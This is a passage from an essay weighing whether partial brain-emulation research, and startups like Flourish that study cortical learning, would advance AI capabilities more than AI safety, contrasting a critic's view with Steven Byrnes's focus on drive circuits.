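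The argument starts from the fact that some aspects of the brain are easier to measure than others. Some regions are easier to reach, common cells are easier to study than rare ones, and electrical signals lasting a few milliseconds are easier to record than changes in gene activity that take hours. Researchers will therefore be able to reproduce some parts of the brain long before they can reproduce all of it.

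AI developers would then adopt whatever worked. They already have the engineers and computers to turn a component of intelligence into a product, and they could train substitutes for the missing parts without caring whether the result stayed human. For example, while an emulation team was still moving from mice to people, AI developers could copy the team's model of mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it on their own tasks.

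An emulation team would probably have a powerful system well before it had one it could trust. A few of the brain's learning mechanisms might be enough to improve an AI system, but a trustworthy person needs nearly all of the brain systems that shape conduct, as patients with prefrontal damage show.

The critic draws the result as a curve of net value against progress. At the start, research has little effect either way. Once researchers have solved about 5% of the problems, the results become useful to AI developers and the curve drops below zero. It stays there until about 95% are solved, then climbs steeply because a complete emulation could help protect people from other AI. The critic uses these percentages only to show that the harmful stretch is much longer than the helpful one.

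A little arithmetic shows what follows for anyone deciding whether to start. Let H be the harm from partial results, B the benefit of a finished emulation and p the chance of finishing. The harm happens on the way, whether or not the project succeeds, so the project is worthwhile only if

p × B > H

If the benefit would be ten times the harm, the chance of finishing has to exceed 10% for a programme to be worthwhile. The critic thinks most programmes will stall partway.

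A project could try to avoid the harm by keeping its partial results secret. But Asimov Press describes the present work as scattered across academic laboratories, which publish their findings. A closed project would need many of the same people and would have to keep its secrets for years. A team could instead copy the brain without trying to understand it, as Sandberg and Bostrom proposed in their roadmap. The critic replies that any method for copying a whole brain could also copy a piece of cortex, which someone else could then train.

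The argument seems to show that a project cannot rely on the value of a finished emulation to justify everything it publishes beforehand. Its weak point is the assumption that the more a result advances emulation, the more useful it is to AI developers. A complete account of how the hypothalamus produces thirst would be a real step towards emulating a person, but it is hard to see how an AI company would use it.

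### Byrnes's answer

Byrnes partly agrees with the critic. If someone announced plans for emulation research without giving details, he would guess, without much confidence, that the work would do more harm than good. But he wants to judge each project by what it would reveal, which he thinks depends mainly on the brain region.

He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm. Anyone who understood it well enough could run something similar on a computer and attach whatever goals they liked, without knowing how the steering subsystem produces human drives.

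This suggests a test for research that supposedly helps safety. If developers must discover something before they can build AGI, they will discover it in time anyway, and publishing it early mainly brings AGI closer. If they can build AGI without it, it may never be discovered unless someone sets out to look. Byrnes puts the cortical algorithm in the first group and the circuits behind drives such as compassion in the second. He hopes researchers will work out the drives first and the cortex much later. If the cortex came first, developers could have a powerful learning system and want to make it kind, but not know how.

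Neuroscientists are mostly working in the order Byrnes fears. By his account, nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They look at the brainstem mainly where it sends reward signals to those areas, because they want to know how a reward changes what an animal has learned. Byrnes instead wants to know how the brain decides that something was rewarding.

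He supports mapping whole brains, even though the maps would include the cortex. Researchers have already published tens of thousands of papers on mouse cortex and a detailed map of one cubic millimetre of it. A larger map would mostly record the connections left by past learning, and the learning rule is difficult to recover from those connections. He expects a map of the drive circuits to add more, because they are less studied and differ greatly from one another.

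By the same reasoning, today's sensory digital twins seem fairly harmless, because they model how visual cortex responds but not how it learned to respond that way. A model of how connections in V1 change with experience would be more worrying. If Byrnes is right that the cortex learns in much the same way throughout, a learning rule found in V1 might also work for language or planning. What researchers model within a region may matter as much as which region they choose.

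Other supporters of brain mapping separate the two kinds of knowledge less carefully. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) summarises a talk by Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, which develops brain-mapping tools. Payne proposed that research on brain-inspired AGI could speed up alignment by studying the circuits behind social instincts and those that control learning. Byrnes would welcome the work on social instincts, but knowledge of the circuits that control learning could be just as useful to someone with no interest in alignment.

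The critic remains sceptical even of Byrnes's plan. Many researchers have promised large safety gains in return for slightly faster AI progress, and the critic thinks the results have mostly been bad. Funders have also been poor at telling the good proposals from the rest. Byrnes replies that this record calls for close scrutiny but cannot show whether a particular proposal is wrong. His argument is stronger, because he can say what the knowledge is for and why an AI company would not need it. Few proposals are this specific, though, and the critic's suspicion is a reasonable starting point for the rest.

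### Recording below the surface

Researchers may end up focusing on the cortex whatever they intend, because the most promising near-term methods for recording a living brain in fine detail reach only its outer millimetres or centimetres, which are mostly cortex.

Newer methods may reach deeper. Researchers can already image blood vessels throughout the head with ultrasound and tiny injected bubbles. The company Merge is developing ultrasound tools. Gene therapies that make cells respond to sound might eventually let such tools pick out single neurons anywhere in the brain, which would be a very large advance on imaging blood vessels.

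Depth is much less of a problem for connectomes, because researchers make them from slices of a dead brain and can slice all the way through. The bias towards the surface therefore affects digital twins, which need recordings from live animals, more than it affects the maps Byrnes wants. The hypothalamus is also small, so mapping it should take far less work than mapping the whole brain.

### Flourish

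The start-up Flourish, founded in 2025 by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams, is now a test of the critic's prediction that AI developers will use what they can learn from the brain. In April 2026 it was in talks with investors at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that by June it had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Bezos.

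Flourish presents its work as a way to save energy. It says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that energy use by more than a factor of ten. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* reports that Flourish wants to use connectomics to design new AI architectures and does not plan to build new chips.

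The company is setting up its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes. The lab will focus partly on cortical columns, groups of neurons that many researchers believe play a key part in how the cortex processes information. One of the company's neuroscientists says it wants to collect data at several scales to discover the brain's core algorithm. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. SiliconANGLE also reports that it plans to offer a continuously learning model for consumer devices in the nearer term.

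This is close to what Byrnes hopes will happen late or not at all. Flourish is studying the cortex and how the brain learns. None of the reported plans mentions the hypothalamus or social drives. Saving energy is a good aim, but the same power supply can run ten times as many copies of a system that needs a tenth of the power.

Flourish supports only part of the critic's argument. It shows that investors will pay for brain research in the hope of better AI, but the company has yet to show that the research produces better AI. Flourish is also looking for the algorithm directly, with far more money than most laboratories have, so it is not an example of results leaking from an emulation project.

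That also makes it harder to say how much harm an emulation project would add. If Flourish finds the algorithm on its own, a later emulation project will reveal little that is new. The critic accepts this, and thinks a race to finish a human emulation might then be justified. If Flourish fails because it lacks data, and an emulation project later publishes that data, the emulation project will have caused the harm.

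### Whether brain data would make much difference

AI developers seem to have taken few ideas from neuroscience so far. The critic concedes this, but says it is because neuroscience is difficult and has not yet produced much worth taking. That is possible, but if so, the record is not evidence for or against the critic's argument.

Region-level models provide limited evidence that a partial model of the brain is not necessarily valuable to AI developers. When AI researchers trained image classifiers and speech models on brain data, the gains were mostly modest, and engineers could often match them without the data. These experiments used the brain's responses, not its learning rules, so they do not rule out a larger gain later.

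Some defenders of emulation doubt that detailed data would reveal an algorithm. AI researchers can read every internal value of a language model, yet they have no general theory of how it works. Byrnes adds that copying low-level parts without understanding them is hopelessly slow. Even the fastest modern computer cannot simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 game *Pong* in real time. The critic replies that developers can train a borrowed component without understanding it. They already build most AI this way, so a lack of understanding would be only a partial safeguard.

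The pace of AI progress is a stronger reason to think the added risk is small. In late 2026, the leading systems are improving quickly without any brain data. If they reach AGI within a few years, brain research will have had little time to speed up its arrival. The critic thinks AGI is probably more than twenty years away, but admits that almost nobody agrees. That timeline would give brain research time to do harm, but recent progress makes it harder to defend.

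But rapid progress also reduces the hoped-for benefit. In 2023 Byrnes thought a map of a whole human brain might be possible in the 2030s if all went well. He now speaks of 2040, or 2050 and later if money is short. He still wants to begin soon, because the work cannot be rushed at the end and would also help if AGI took longer than expected. But if AGI arrives first, its designers will have to choose its rewards without the map.

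Some defenders think emulation would be the safest thing to fund if governments slowed AI development by treaty, perhaps with the help of social pressure on researchers. The critic thinks it would then be especially dangerous, because emulation research could supply the algorithms that the pause was meant to hold back. The hope for emulation also assumes that a human brain can do something important that AI still cannot, so a project that put this ability into a computer would have something to offer AI developers.

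The objection that partial emulation adds more to AI capability than to safety is hard to answer for anyone who wants emulation because it would be powerful. It is much weaker against a study of how mice satisfy a need for company, since nobody expects the result to be a powerful mind.

### Evidence that would separate these views

The most useful evidence would come from a fair comparison of brain-inspired and ordinary AI. Suppose Flourish built a system around a circuit or learning rule from cortical columns. With the same data and computing power, it could also train an ordinary system and a version of the first with the brain-derived part scrambled. If the brain-inspired system learned much faster than both, the critic would have good evidence that partial knowledge of the brain adds to capability. If the scrambled version learned just as fast, any improvement over the ordinary system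 would have come from ordinary engineering.

Researchers could test Byrnes's claim by training one system with rewards modelled on a social drive and another with rewards that engineers designed without brain data, then putting both in unfamiliar situations where helping someone requires a sacrifice. They should also compare the two systems on tasks that don't involve people. Byrnes would be right about the value of drive circuits if the brain-based rewards made a system more considerate but no more capable. If they improved capability as much as consideration, his distinction between the two kinds of region would be less useful.

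Failure by Flourish to make a breakthrough by 2031 would be harder to interpret, because cortical algorithms may be of little use to AI or five years may have been too short to find them. There would be stronger evidence that they are of little use if neuroscientists established how cortical columns learn and published the details, and AI developers then found nothing in them that improved their systems.
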